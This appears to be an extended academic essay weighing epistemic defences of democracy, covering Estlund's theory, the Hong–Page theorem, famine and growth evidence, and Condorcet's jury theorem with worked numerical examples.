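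Within politics, Estlund's main reason is what economists call the problem of second best. When one desirable condition fails, meeting the others may no longer be the best policy. People have a duty not to interrupt when others generally wait their turn, but perhaps not when everybody interrupts. Following Herbert Marcuse, a philosopher who thought that the owners of capital had disproportionate control over public debate, Estlund argues that disruptive protest can sometimes offset the influence of power. If someone puts a gun to my head during an argument and I put one to his, we are even further from an ideal discussion, but his threat does less to determine who wins (page 201). The aim is to reach roughly the conclusions that the model deliberation would have reached, by very different means.

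Estlund allows such tactics only to people whose views power has kept from a fair hearing, and they may not suppress an opposing view so thoroughly that the public never hears of it. Legislatures and other formal bodies should stay closer to the model, because they are able to. But someone has to judge which views lack a fair hearing. An observer can measure each side's spending and television appearances, but a view may also get little attention because people have considered it and found it weak. Telling that apart from unfair neglect requires some opinion of the view's merits.

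He also describes a smaller departure from equality, with figures, on pages 197 and 198. Suppose that each of a city's 200,000 voters can contribute $5 to political campaigns, and that people may then buy up to five extra vouchers, each worth $50 to a campaign. The price rises steeply, from $50 for the first voucher to $469 for the fifth. The surplus pays for free or cheap vouchers for everyone who buys none. If 5 per cent of voters buy at least one and 1 per cent buy all five, those free vouchers are worth about $14. The smallest contribution rises from $5 to $19, the largest is $255, and the total goes from $1 million to about $5.1 million. Political input is then greater but less equal. Estlund thinks both quantity and equality help a society decide well, and he admits that he can't say whether the exchange would be a net gain.

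That seriously limits the use of structural arguments in designing institutions. Designers can use them to identify features that help or harm, but to judge a reform that brings some of each, they also need to know how large the effects are.

### The Hong–Page theorem

A second, more precise structural argument comes from a theorem that the social scientists Lu Hong and Scott Page published in 2004, which people often summarize as "diversity trumps ability". For example, suppose there are four possible plans, worth 1, 2, 3 and 4 points. Problem-solvers start from some plan, move to a better one if they can find it, and stop when they can't. Those of type A can move from plan 1 or plan 2 straight to plan 4, but they can't improve plan 3. Those of type B can only move from plan 3 to plan 4. If each starting plan is equally likely, type A averages 3.75 points and type B averages 2.75.

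In a crowd of a thousand people, half of each type, the ten best individuals are all As. Ten As get stuck at plan 3 just as one does, so this team also averages 3.75. Ten people chosen at random have about a 99.8 per cent chance of including both types, and a team with both types always reaches plan 4. The random team therefore does better than the team of the best individuals.

The general theorem similarly assumes that no single problem-solver always finds the best solution, that someone in the pool can improve on any solution short of the best, and that one type of problem-solver is better on average than all the others. If the pool is large enough, the best individuals are all copies of that type, while a large random team includes every type.

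The political theorist Hélène Landemore relies on this result in *Democratic Reason* (2012) to argue that including many people brings in more ways of thinking about a problem. Her conclusion is stronger than Estlund's. Williams reports that she expects government by the many to decide better than government by any smaller group, if certain assumptions she considers reasonable hold. Siscoe also attributes this view to her in *Epistemic Democracy and the Truth Connection*. On this view, a diverse group does better because its members bring more possible solutions and more reasons for and against each.

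In 2014 the mathematician Abigail Thompson criticized the theorem in an article subtitled "an example of the misuse of mathematics in the social sciences". Her main complaint, which the example supports, is that the theorem has little content beyond its assumptions. The random team wins because it has someone for every obstacle, and the assumptions guarantee that such people exist. The team of the best loses because its ten members all get stuck in the same place. A government choosing an expert panel would not have to pick ten people with identical skills, and the theorem doesn't show that a random group of citizens would beat a varied panel. It does show that a group can have too many similar experts, which is useful to know but a much weaker claim than Landemore's.

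The theorem also assumes that all the problem-solvers rank the plans in the same, correct order. If the Bs thought plan 2 was better than plan 4 and knew how to get from plan 4 to plan 2, they would keep moving the team back to plan 2, the As would keep moving it to plan 4, and the team would never settle. Hong and Page's assumption is an exact version of Estlund's looser one, that people can tell an improvement when they see one.

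### Recognising a good reason

Estlund says that this condition is self-explanatory as long as readers grant that there are good reasons for political decisions. But his argument depends heavily on it. If a group met all his other conditions but usually found bad arguments more convincing than good ones, giving everyone unlimited time to speak would probably make its decisions worse.

In the earlier *Beyond Fairness and Deliberation*, Estlund explains why the condition can't be purely procedural. He criticises theorists who praise deliberation for responding to better reasons but deny that its outcomes are better by any independent standard. If a procedure favours the better reasons, he argues, those reasons are better by a standard that doesn't depend on the procedure. Anyone who wants to check whether a real group recognises good reasons will need such a standard too.

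She could begin with questions that have settled answers, giving people sound and unsound arguments about arithmetic or the results of past policies and seeing which ones persuade them. People who usually fell for the unsound arguments would fail the test, and she wouldn't need any view about justice to run it. But people who are good at judging arguments about inflation may still be bad at judging arguments about who deserves help with it.

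A second test would borrow from Regnault and vary something that should not matter. The observer could give different groups the same argument about a disputed tax, attributing it to a banker in one group and a nurse in another. If one version is much more persuasive, and the speaker's occupation is irrelevant to the argument, people are responding to something other than the reason given. This test works even when nobody knows whether the tax is just, but it can detect only certain failures. For example, a group whose members share a prejudice against the poor might pass every time.

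So we can partly check the condition, and we can find that some groups don't meet it. To confirm that a group meets it on questions of justice, we would need some agreement about which reasons are good. People on both sides of a dispute can often agree that a particular argument is bad, so we wouldn't need agreement about which policy is right. Estlund could use this shared judgment of arguments, and it would probably satisfy his requirement of acceptability, but it may not extend to the arguments that divide people most.

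Siscoe also argues that even if deliberation gives citizens better-justified beliefs, it may not give them truer ones, because philosophers have not established how justification is connected to truth. In one standard example, a demon deceives a person about everything. Her experiences are just like ours, so she seems to have equally good reasons for her beliefs, but most of those beliefs are false. Similarly, if a town's only newspaper printed falsified crime figures, its citizens might discuss the figures carefully, share every reason they have, and still adopt the wrong policy. Siscoe doesn't regard the difficulties as decisive.

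A "good reason" here can mean either a consideration that really does favour the right decision or one that a sensible person would find convincing given her information. In the first sense, people who recognise good reasons will tend to decide well, but it is hard to check whether someone recognises them. In the second sense, checking is easier, but sensible people with bad information can all be wrong.

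### Conditions nobody can confirm

Williams extends his doubt about elections to deliberation, because he thinks nobody can tell whether a real discussion meets the conditions that a structural argument assumes. Following the philosopher of science Nancy Cartwright, he compares democratic procedures to public policies. The Mexican programme Progresa improved child welfare by paying mothers who met certain conditions, and thirty countries copied it. Many of the copies failed because those countries lacked the clinics that had monitored children's nutrition in Mexico. Deliberation may likewise work in one place and fail in another, for reasons that a general description of it leaves out.

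His main worry is what he calls Trojan horses, conceptions of justice that cynical people design to serve their own interests while looking public-spirited. Bad deliberation could spread these conceptions rather than expose them, as good deliberation would. Some theorists reply that discussion makes voters more competent, but Williams answers that this doesn't solve the problem, because someone then has to show that the discussion was good enough.

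Williams illustrates this with the 2016 Brexit referendum. The Leave campaign made misleading claims about the cost of EU membership. If experts agree that the claims were misleading, and polls show that many voters believed them, that is some reason to doubt the referendum's reliability. But the claims may have changed too few votes to matter, or may even have led mistaken voters to the right decision. Williams concludes that nobody can say whether the lies made a reliable referendum unreliable without first knowing which result was correct.

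This seems slightly too strong. Researchers could estimate how many votes a false claim changed without any view about whether Britain should have left the EU. They couldn't learn from such a study whether the changed votes made the outcome better or worse. And if a lie happened to improve the outcome of one referendum, that would not show that lies are harmless in general. Williams's claim that inspecting the process can't establish reliability precisely is easier to defend. This imprecision matters because Estlund requires a procedure to be better than random, and a little interference could push one that is only slightly better below that threshold.

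Estlund doesn't claim to have shown that any existing democracy is above the threshold. On page 165 he says that this would take much more detail about institutions and more empirical research. In *Reply to Copp, Gaus, Richardson, and Edmundson* (2011), he calls his claim about deliberation a "provisional leap". He compares it to Darwin's theory, which needed some mechanism by which parents pass on traits. Darwin had no good evidence for any particular mechanism, but the theory was still worth pursuing. To see what theory of authority would follow, Estlund likewise assumes that deliberation can improve people's judgement. He adds that the attractions of the resulting theory are no evidence for the assumption. This is a reasonable way to develop a theory, but it isn't enough for a citizen to decide whether to trust her own parliament.

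### Gaus and Ingham

Gaus finds Estlund's considerations suggestive but unconvincing. He asks for a test, and he also questions the scope of the claim and the mechanism behind it. One of his objections, as Estlund reports it, concerns relativism. Suppose Alf and Betty come from different communities, and each uses "just" to mean just by the standards of their own community. Then they aren't disagreeing about anything, so it is hard to see how discussion could make either of them more accurate. Estlund replies that he makes claims only for people who address a common question, such as what is just for the community they share, which they could do even if relativism were true. The reply works, but it makes the argument less useful where citizens don't share a standard.

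Gaus also doubts that voters in a mass society can handle all the information their decisions require. Estlund concedes that he has no systematic account of how discussion raises competence. He replies that the usual arguments against voters are equally impressionistic and don't show that the problem is fatal. If both sides are arguing without empirical evidence, Estlund's theory remains viable, but their exchange isn't positive evidence that voters do better than chance.

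Ingham asks whether epistemic arguments for democracy are compatible with the view that disagreement about laws is a permanent feature of politics. Suppose a losing voter is 80 per cent sure that a bill is unjust, and it passes by a procedure that she believes is right 95 per cent of the time on such questions. If she treats the result as evidence, her confidence that the bill is unjust should fall to about 17 per cent. If everyone accepted that the procedure was so reliable, much disagreement should disappear after each vote. Its persistence would suggest that people either don't accept the epistemic argument or don't revise their beliefs accordingly.

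Estlund's modest claim largely avoids this. If the voter thinks the procedure is right only 55 per cent of the time, her confidence should fall from 80 to about 77 per cent. She can go on opposing the bill and still regard the procedure as better than a coin flip. Estlund says he isn't trying to give citizens decisive reasons to believe that the majority is correct. But Ingham also asks how anyone could justify the reliability claim to people who disagree about outcomes. A lower figure makes it easier for people with different views of justice to agree on the figure, but it doesn't settle how to justify it.

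### Comparing democracy with its rivals

Democrats may not have to measure reliability. Williams accepts that they need only show that the evidence favours democracy over rule by experts. Comparing two procedures can be easier than measuring how reliable either one is. For example, we can have good reason to think that students working together will outscore a student working alone without knowing what score either will get.

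Estlund's own comparison depends heavily on what people could reasonably doubt. John Stuart Mill proposed giving educated citizens extra votes. Graduates have differed from other citizens in race, gender and religion, and a defender of Mill could correct for those differences. Estlund argues that someone could still reasonably suspect the educated of other, unidentified biases. He doesn't say that everyone should share this suspicion, but he thinks that because it is reasonable, Mill's scheme isn't acceptable to all qualified points of view.

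Several critics have answered that people can have equally reasonable doubts about democracy. This seems to be a real difficulty, because if an unproven suspicion of hidden bias can block the claim that the educated would rule better, it is not clear why a similar suspicion about voters shouldn't block the claim that they do better than random. Estlund has replied to this elsewhere, but his 2011 essay mostly defends using such suspicions against rule by the educated.

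Comparisons are also harder when the alternatives differ in several ways at once. *Experimental Democracy* (Gerlsbeck, 2013) describes a dispute that followed the collapse of Iceland's banks in 2008. Parliament accepted a deal to reimburse the British and Dutch governments for compensating their citizens, the president vetoed it, and voters then rejected it in a referendum. Both procedures were democratic, and experts disagreed about the deal. Estlund's mechanism partly supports each side, because the referendum drew on more people but members of parliament had more time to discuss the details. Gerlsbeck concludes that no single procedure is likely to be reliable on every kind of question, and would rather design institutions that get feedback on their decisions and adapt. Such feedback requires people to recognise at least some of their mistakes afterwards.

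Beating the experts also does not satisfy Estlund's first requirement, which is to beat a random choice. A lottery uses no knowledge, but neither prejudice nor a dishonest campaign can bias its result. Voters who share a false belief can repeatedly do worse than a lottery. Estlund accepts this on page 235, where he says that it is not trivial to assume that a group is even as good as random on the questions where nobody has checked.

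## War, famine and other agreed disasters as a test of democracy

Some political failures are easy to recognise without a theory of justice. People who disagree about taxes and abortion can agree that a government did badly if it let a preventable famine happen. Estlund therefore supplements his structural argument by proposing to look at how well democracies avoid a short list of disasters, and to infer from that record how well they decide other questions.

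### Six disasters

Estlund calls the disasters *primary bads* and lists six: war, famine, economic collapse, political collapse, epidemic and genocide. Each must be serious enough that failing to prevent it would outweigh many small successes. The list must be varied enough for us to learn something from it about other political questions, but also manageable, so he stops at six instead of listing thousands. It must also serve its purpose from every qualified point of view, so he leaves out the damnation of souls, which only some of those views count as a danger.

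Some grave injustices are missing too. He calls racial apartheid a disaster but leaves it out, hoping that a government's record on genocide will be a good enough guide to its record on apartheid. Justified wars don't count as failures, and neither does the collapse of a regime that was doing more harm than the collapse itself. He also counts the decisions of judges and appointed agencies as democratic if their authority goes back to an election. So the test applies to a whole political system, and a country could do well on it because of a competent civil service, even if its voters were foolish.

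Estlund says democracy has to do far better than a random choice on these six matters, and we have to know why. We could then suppose that it also does better than random overall, when more important decisions count for more. He says it would be absurd to vindicate democracy just by showing that it beats a random choice on the six. He doesn't carry out this test, and he concedes on page 163 that a government could do well on the list and still do terribly when judged by the whole truth about justice.

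### What a good score can hide

Suppose a government makes 100 decisions, each between a right option and a wrong one. Six concern disasters and the other 94 are ordinary. In the table, each disaster decision has 50 times the weight of an ordinary one.

| Decisions | Number | Weight of each | Total weight | Share right | Weight of right decisions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Disasters | 6 | 50 | 300 | 90% | 270 |
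| Ordinary | 94 | 1 | 94 | 40% | 37.6 |
| All | 100 | | 394 | 43% | 307.6 |

The weighted score is 307.6 out of 394, or 78 per cent, where coin tosses would average 50 per cent. Yet the government does worse than a coin toss on the 94 ordinary decisions among its 100, and it would still score about 69 per cent if it got all 94 wrong.

This might not trouble Estlund, since his theory requires the weighted score, and most people would rather have a government that prevents famines than one that sets sensible parking rules. But a citizen can learn almost nothing from the score about whether to trust the government on an ordinary tax bill.

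The result also depends on the weights, and he doesn't supply any. The same government scores 52 per cent and passes if a disaster decision counts five times as much as an ordinary one, but scores 48 per cent and fails if it counts three times as much. Two citizens who agreed about which decisions were right could still disagree about whether the government had passed, because they weighted the decisions differently.

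Random choice is also not an obvious benchmark for real disasters, because most countries, including some very badly governed ones, get through most years without a famine. A rich country that chose its policies by lottery might avoid famine too. Researchers therefore usually compare democracies with autocracies. That comparison is sensible, but it doesn't show that democracies do better than random choice, because an autocrat who starves a rebellious region may do much worse than a lottery would.

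### Famine and epidemics

The economist Amartya Sen wrote in 1999 that no famine had ever occurred in a functioning democracy. He argued that leaders who face elections and a free press have strong political reasons not to let people starve. The word "functioning" makes the claim hard to refute, since a defender can always say that a democracy with a famine wasn't functioning.

In the World Peace Foundation's *Famine in the Dark* (2025), the famine researcher Alex de Waal compares the foundation's historical famine records with a freedom of expression score from 0 to 1. His graph for India begins in 1900 and shows five famines. Three came before independence in 1947, including the Bengal famine of 1943, which killed 3 million people. Two came afterwards, in Bihar in 1966–67 and in Maharashtra in 1973, although freedom of expression was much greater.

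Comparing India at different times removes differences in geography, but much besides its government changed over those decades. Our World in Data attributes the worldwide decline in famine deaths to technology, economic development and the spread of stable democracies. The Bengal famine is also hard to classify, because Britain was a democracy at home but the people who starved had no vote in its elections. Estlund thinks governments are responsible mainly for their own people, and it isn't clear whether that includes the subjects of an empire.

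Across other countries, de Waal finds that the deadliest famines mostly struck where expression was least free. The exceptions are Malawi, Niger and southern Sudan in 1988, when Sudan had a parliamentary government. He suggests that Malawi's government had almost no room to act, and that the famine in Niger hit people who had little political influence. His conclusion that the hypothesis is confirmed seems too strong, because his graphs don't adjust for wealth or war and he explains the exceptions after seeing them.

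The records are also uncertain. The World Peace Foundation's *Famine Datasets Methodological Annex* (2025) adds 21 entries to the dataset and revises the death estimates for 22. De Waal reports that authorities almost everywhere try to stop or manipulate the monitoring of famine. If repressive governments hide more deaths than others do, the true gap between them and democracies is wider than the recorded one. But any standard for judging governments is weaker if those governments can alter it.

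In *Famine mortality, rational political inactivity, and international food aid*, Plümper and Neumayer (2007) used a statistical model to compare 130 countries between 1972 and 2000. They left out developed countries, so their result doesn't come from comparing rich democracies with poor dictatorships. They argue that even an elected government may gain politically by doing nothing if a famine affects few people. Their results fit this argument, since famine deaths were lower in democracies but did happen there, and democracies acted more decisively when a famine affected a larger share of the population and more foreign food aid was available.

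Sudden cuts in food aid also help separate the effect of government from the effect of wealth, because they show how different governments respond to a similar shock. Gamso (2024), in *Food aid shocks and food insecurity*, studied such cuts using data from 110 countries between 2000 and 2020. Democracies tended to find other ways of keeping people fed, while autocracies did not. The comparison is less reliable if donors cut aid because of something the receiving government had done. Together these studies support a weaker claim than Sen's: that democracies are better than autocracies at preventing hunger and famine deaths, though they sometimes fail.

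Epidemics are harder to score. Hall (2024), in *Normative Consent and Epistemic Conceptions of Democratic Authority*, remarks in a footnote that Covid-19 seems to show real democracies failing to avoid even a primary bad, though he allows that American democracy may not be the kind Estlund has in mind. Raw death counts cannot settle whether democracies failed, because a country with an older population will have more deaths than a younger country with the same policies, and a government that hides deaths will appear to have prevented them.

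### Democracy and economic growth

Growth is only loosely related to economic collapse, since a country can grow slowly for decades without collapsing, but there are many more data on growth. In a leading 2019 study, Daron Acemoglu and colleagues estimated how much richer countries become after they democratize. *Using Multiple Outcomes to Adjust Standard Errors for Spatial Correlation* (2025) describes their design, which covers 175 countries from 1960 to 2010. The model compares each country with itself over time, which removes lasting differences such as geography, and it also removes changes that affect all countries in a given year. It controls for income in the previous four years because a recession may help to bring down a dictator, and the recovery that follows could look like a benefit of democracy.

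They estimated that democracy raises income per person by 21.2 per cent in the long run, with a standard error of 7.2, so the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 7 to 35 per cent. Most of this comes from small gains accumulating. If democracy adds 0.8 per cent to income every year, and 96 per cent of any gain lasts into the next year, the total approaches 0.8 divided by 0.04, or 20 per cent. If only 94 per cent lasts, the total approaches 13 per cent.

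The long-run figure is therefore sensitive to assumptions about how economies adjust. The standard model assumes that worldwide changes, such as new technology, affect every country equally and that all countries adjust at the same speed. *The Output Convergence Debate Revisited* (2026) develops methods that relax both assumptions. Acemoglu and colleagues had allowed different trends for 14 groups of countries, defined by region and initial regime, but some groups were very small.

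Acemoglu and colleagues also used waves of democratization in the surrounding region as an instrument, meaning something that makes democratization more likely but should have no other effect on growth. This helps only if a neighbour's turn to democracy doesn't affect a country's economy in some other way, for example through trade. To check whether a few unusual observations were driving the result, they dropped those that the model fitted badly and estimated again. But this procedure discards some data even when nothing is wrong with them, and it makes the remaining errors look too small. After correcting for this in *A Simple Robust Procedure in Instrumental Variables Regression*, Jiao (2026) could no longer rule out an effect of zero at the usual 5 per cent level, but also found little evidence that democracy holds growth back.

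A study of one country avoids averaging over very different places. *Difference-in-differences with as few as two cross-sectional units* (2024) uses a method that needs only one country that democratized and one comparison country. It estimates that Benin's economy would on average have shrunk from the early 1990s to 2018 if it had stayed an autocracy, but this result could reflect other events in either country. Overall, democracy probably doesn't make countries poorer and may well make them richer, but the size of the benefit is very uncertain.

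### Do voters reward the right candidate?

None of this shows whether voters deserve the credit. Berger and Sales (2020), in *Testing epistemic democracy's claims for majority rule*, studied voters directly, using surveys from US presidential elections. They chose economic growth because nearly all voters want it, and measured it by the yearly change in income after tax and inflation. For each extra percentage point of growth, the odds of a respondent voting for the president's party rose by about 10 to 32 per cent, after allowing for factors such as party loyalty, race and personal finances. The link almost vanished once the model included respondents' beliefs about the national economy. This suggests that growth affects votes mainly through people's beliefs about it, which were fairly accurate.

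Berger and Sales then asked what would have happened if voters had known nothing about current conditions. They replaced each year's beliefs with the average belief over all the elections from 1980 to 2016. In their model, the popular vote would have gone the other way in 1980, 1992, 2000, 2008 and 2016. (Their conclusion gives a wider range, from three elections to eight.)

The study shows that voters reward the president's party when incomes have grown. Williams describes it as evidence that voters usually choose the candidate who is better for growth, but it doesn't show that, because nobody observes how the economy would have done under the losing candidate. Berger and Sales point out that past income growth helps to predict future growth, since good years tend to follow good years. But if growth tends to continue whoever is president, past growth gives no reason to prefer one candidate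 to the other.

Williams raises a different objection, that the candidate who is better for growth may not be the right one to elect, since a competent voter might put a civil rights bill or the risk of war first. Berger and Sales claim only that voters' knowledge helps the candidate who is better on one issue that nearly everyone cares about. The objection would be serious if they claimed to have measured competence in general.

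### Disputed disasters and extra effort

Williams also doubts that the disasters are as uncontroversial as the test requires. Some people would count only war, genocide and similar violence, while others would add deaths from suicide and drug overdoses. Even people who agree that unjustified wars belong on the list may disagree about whether the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq were unjustified. A reliable democracy may fail the test if the list is long enough to include lesser failures, and an unreliable one may pass if the list is short. Scoring democracies on both a long and a short list doesn't help, he argues, because some people will still think the long list is too short or the short list too long.

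No list of disasters will satisfy everyone, but the regress this creates matters only if the choice of list changes the verdict. Researchers can score governments on several lists and see whether democracies still score better. If they do, people can accept the comparison without agreeing about Iraq. If the ranking changes from one list to the next, the regress objection succeeds.

His second objection seems harder to answer. People have more to lose from a disaster than from an ordinary mistake, so voters and politicians may try harder to avoid one. A good record on disasters would then be a poor guide to everything else, just as a thermometer can be right at its fixed points and wrong in between. Hall traces the problem to the criteria for the list. The disasters differ in subject, but because they were chosen for their weight, they are all obviously and extremely important. He points out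 that people who all want to avoid an epidemic may still disagree about healthcare, and infers that their agreement about the disaster is no evidence of how well they can choose a health policy.

Hall goes too far when he says that the argument shows only that democracies can recognise disasters as bad, because a government that prevents a famine also has to find policies that work. Still, the famine studies lend some support to the worry about effort. If democracies prevent famine because voters punish leaders who allow it, we can expect them to do well on other failures that are easy to see and hurt many voters, such as long power cuts. We have less reason to expect this when the harm is slow or falls on a group with few votes. Estlund observes that even the largest famines usually affect a small fraction of a country's people, so self-interested voting won't prevent them. Preventing one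 would then be evidence that citizens care about justice. But Plümper and Neumayer found democracies less decisive on famines that affect only a small fraction of the population.

If democracy were reliable only about disasters, one could also ask why experts shouldn't decide everything else. Jay (2009), in *Keeping Truth Safe From Democracy*, adds that facts about how to prevent a famine or an epidemic are ordinary facts, which some people may know much better than others. Estlund accepts that one could test rule by experts against the same disasters, but replies that good evidence would be hard to get, so in practice people would have to rely on disputed claims about who is likely to do better. That is a fair point about most forms of expert rule, which nobody has tried, but it also makes any existing record more important.

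### Hannon's two replies

Hannon defends this kind of extrapolation, which he calls calibration. He answers critics who dispute the list of disasters by adding more comparisons. Democracies generally don't fight each other or murder their own citizens in large numbers, and they tend to be freer and more prosperous. With these additions, the case depends less on any single item, but each comparison still requires accounting for wealth and other causes.

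He also suggests calibrating on questions outside politics. In one puzzle, people see four cards and have to test a rule such as "if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other". If the cards show E, K, 4 and 7, they should turn over the E and the 7. Only about 15 per cent of people get this kind of puzzle right alone, but up to 80 per cent do after a group discussion. The gain probably depends on how easy the answer is to explain. Once someone points out that a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule, the others can see it for themselves, but few political arguments can be settled so clearly.

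His other reply, which he takes from Gerlsbeck, is that we can ask whether a decision improved on the status quo, which is a weaker test than whether it was the right one. Suppose everyone is unhappy about slow growth, but they disagree about whether to cut taxes or increase public spending. If either would help, though not equally, people can agree afterwards that things got better, even if the losing side still thinks its plan would have worked faster.

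This is often a more practical question, and it applies to many problems short of disaster, such as homelessness and violent crime. Someone still has to show that the decision caused the improvement, since a slow economy may recover by itself. The test is also easier than the one Estlund set, because if both plans would help, a government that chose by tossing a coin would pass too. To show that voters did better than a coin toss, we would need cases where at least one of the options would have failed to improve things.

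## Majority votes and what they reveal about voters' accuracy

The best-known mathematical argument for majority rule also depends on whether voters do better than a coin toss. The French mathematician Condorcet published this argument, now called the jury theorem, in 1785. Suppose a group votes on a question with two possible answers, exactly one of which is correct. Every voter has the same probability p of choosing the correct answer, and the voters are statistically independent, so learning that one of them was right doesn't change the chance that another was. If p is above one half, a majority is more likely to be right than a single voter, and that chance approaches certainty as the group grows.

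With an odd number of voters N, the majority is right when at least m = (N + 1)/2 of them are. The probability of that is

P = Σ [N! / (i! (N − i)!)] × pⁱ × (1 − p)ᴺ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = m to i = N.

Each term is the probability that exactly i voters are right. If three voters are each right 60 per cent of the time, all three are right with probability 0.216 and exactly two with probability 0.432, so the majority is right 64.8 per cent of the time, a small gain over one voter. Large groups gain much more.

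| Number of voters | Majority right if each voter is right 51% of the time | Majority right if each voter is right 49% of the time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 51% | 49% |
| 1,001 | 74% | 26% |
| 10,001 | 98% | 2% |

(Estlund prints 69 and 99.97 per cent for groups of 1,000 and 10,000 at 51 per cent accuracy, but the formula doesn't give those figures.) The pattern follows from the law of large numbers. If we toss many coins that each have a 51 per cent chance of landing heads, very nearly 51 per cent will land heads, so more than half will.

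### Which side of one half

The last column shows that a difference of two percentage points in the average voter's accuracy turns a nearly infallible electorate into one that is nearly always wrong. The theorem therefore helps defend democracy only if we already know whether the average voter's accuracy is above or below one half. Estlund made this point in 1993 in a remark about whether the average voter is better than a coin flip. As Williams quotes him, his complaint was that "we don't know whether it is or not", rather than that voters fall below the threshold.

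Voters who have picked up the same false information can do worse than if they knew nothing and flipped a coin. Estlund's example is the US Congress, where Democrats and Republicans vote against each other on many issues. On a yes-or-no question that divides them, one party is right exactly when the other is wrong. If one party is right on 60 per cent of such questions, the other is right on 40 per cent. So unless both are right on exactly 50 per cent, one group of full-time politicians is doing worse than a coin on these questions.

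Estlund's second objection, which he calls the *disjunction problem*, concerns what "random" means. Suppose a town can build no bridge, a two-lane bridge or a four-lane bridge, and the right decision is to build none. The seemingly modest assumption that voters do slightly better than random gives them, say, a 34 per cent chance of choosing correctly. If the council instead asks only whether to build a bridge, and leaves the number of lanes for later, there are two options, and the same assumption gives the voters a chance of more than 50 per cent. The assumed chance rises even though the voters have learned nothing, because the council has merged two options into one.

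The options in most political choices can be divided or merged like this. A bridge, for example, can also be built now or later, and in one place or another. Estlund concludes on pages 229 and 230 of *Democratic Authority* that no way of counting the options lets us assume, without further argument, that voters are better than random. For example, each of the blind men around the elephant has good reason to answer "no" and is wrong.

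He still uses random choice as his standard for democracy. This is consistent, because he argues that discussion raises a group above that level and doesn't assume that the group starts above it. But using this standard means that whoever writes the ballot affects how hard it is to meet.

Large numbers of voters also help less when there are more than two options. If each voter has a 34 per cent chance of choosing the right option and a 33 per cent chance of choosing each of two wrong ones, the right option wins a plurality among 1,001 voters only about 49 per cent of the time. That chance approaches certainty only with a much larger electorate.

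### One trial or many trials

Even when voters choose between only two options, the theorem's assumptions are hard to justify together. In *The Premises of Condorcet's Jury Theorem Are Not Simultaneously Justified*, Dietrich (2008) argues that people usually defend competence using one notion of probability and independence using another. His example is a panel of judges deciding whether to convict.

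If we consider a single trial and hold fixed the evidence and everything else that could influence more than one judge, the votes are plausibly independent, because only private matters can still vary, such as how well each judge slept. But the judges may not be competent on this trial. For example, an innocent defendant may have confessed to protect the real murderer. An observer who sees that the evidence points strongly towards guilt can infer that almost every judge will vote to convict, and so that their competence on this case is close to either 1 or 0. To know which, he would have to know whether the defendant did it.

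If a trial is drawn at random from all criminal trials, competence is plausible again, because misleading evidence is presumably the exception. But independence fails, because if we learn that 99 of the first 100 voters got the case wrong, we should suspect that the evidence was misleading and expect the next voter to get it wrong too.

Suppose that 80 per cent of cases are straightforward, and each voter has a 70 per cent chance of getting them right. The other 20 per cent are misleading, and each voter has only a 30 per cent chance. On average, a voter is right 62 per cent of the time. If we put 0.62 into the formula, a group of 1,001 is almost certain to be right. But the group actually gets almost every straightforward case right and almost every misleading case wrong, so it is right about 80 per cent of the time, and adding more voters wouldn't help. It still does better than a single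 voter. Dietrich finds the claim that larger groups do better than smaller ones much more believable than the claim that they approach certainty. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016), in *Jury Theorems*, describe a fundamental tension between independence and competence in most results of this kind.

Dietrich's case for competence across many trials is weaker than his case against independence. He argues that being wrong more often than right would be unstable, because a person who noticed it could reverse all his judgements. A weather forecaster would notice, but a voter who is usually wrong about justice might never find out. If voters' competence can be shown only by identifying the correct decisions, then, as Peter points out, a defence of democracy based on the jury theorem faces her authority dilemma again.

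### Reading competence from the size of a majority

Goodin and Estlund (2004), in *The persuasiveness of democratic majorities*, use the theorem to infer voters' competence from how the vote splits. If many independent voters each have the same chance of being right, the share who are right will be very close to that chance. So when 60 per cent of a large electorate votes one way and 40 per cent the other, the voters' competence on that question must be about 0.60 or about 0.40, though we can't tell which from the split alone.

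They suggest that a "principle of charity", our ordinary presumption that other people are more likely to be right than wrong, can help with the choice. A charitable observer will find it hard to believe that voters were only 30 per cent reliable after a vote of 70 to 30, but easy to believe that they were 49.9 per cent reliable after a vote of 50.1 to 49.9. Landslides therefore deserve more trust than narrow wins. Most people already think so, but the original theorem does not imply it for large electorates.

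The vote can also show that the assumptions were false. Goodin and Estlund mention the US Senate's vote on the Gulf of Tonkin resolution, which led to a wider war in Vietnam. The resolution passed by 88 to 2, or 98 per cent (they give the count as 98 to 2). It isn't credible that senators are either 98 or 2 per cent reliable on such a question. More probably they were all relying on the same source, President Johnson's fabrications. Similarly, if a racially charged proposal wins by 90 to 10 in an electorate that is 90 per cent white and 10 per cent black, we should suspect that people voted by race.

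Williams has three complaints about this method. First, opinion leaders and private interests affect every election to some extent. Second, the method can reveal their presence but not whether they changed the result from right to wrong. Third, he sees no more reason to presume that laypeople are competent in politics than in computer science.

A more basic difficulty is that Goodin and Estlund infer voters' competence on one particular question. If a large electorate voted 60 to 40, saying that voters' competence was 0.60 is the same as saying that the majority was right. Choosing 0.60 over 0.40 out of charity therefore presumes an answer to the original question. The method is better for identifying votes to distrust, because a 98 per cent majority is suspicious whichever side was right.

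### Three judges and no answer key

A series of votes by the same people contains more information than one vote, because it shows how often each pair of voters agrees. Suppose three judges answer the same long list of yes-or-no questions, and nobody knows the correct answers. We assume each judge's errors are independent of the others', and each judge is equally accurate whether the correct answer is yes or no.

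Two judges agree when both are right or both are wrong. If their accuracies are p and q, they agree at a rate of pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). The formula is simpler if each judge has a score equal to twice their accuracy minus one, which is 1 for a perfect judge, 0 for one who guesses by coin flip and −1 for one who is always wrong. Two judges with scores a and b agree at a rate of (1 + ab)/2, so doubling the agreement rate and subtracting one gives the product of their scores.

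Say that judges 1 and 2 agree on 62 per cent of the questions, judges 1 and 3 on 65 per cent, and judges 2 and 3 on 60 per cent. The three products are 0.24, 0.30 and 0.20. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third leaves the square of judge 1's score:

0.24 × 0.30 / 0.20 = 0.36

Judge 1's score is then 0.6, so judge 2's is 0.4 and judge 3's is 0.5. Their accuracies are 80, 70 and 75 per cent, and we have found them without knowing any of the correct answers. Two judges would not have been enough, because one agreement rate can't determine two scores.

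But 0.36 is also the square of −0.6. Reversing all three signs gives accuracies of 20, 30 and 25 per cent and the same agreement rates, so collecting more votes cannot show which solution is correct.

This is the same kind of ambiguity that Goodin and Estlund found, but it is much easier to resolve because one choice settles the accuracy of all three judges, whereas they have to make a new choice at every election. Eleven questions with known answers would normally be enough to make that choice, provided they are of the same kind as the rest. If judge 1 is 80 per cent accurate, there is only about a 1 per cent chance that he gets fewer than six of them right.

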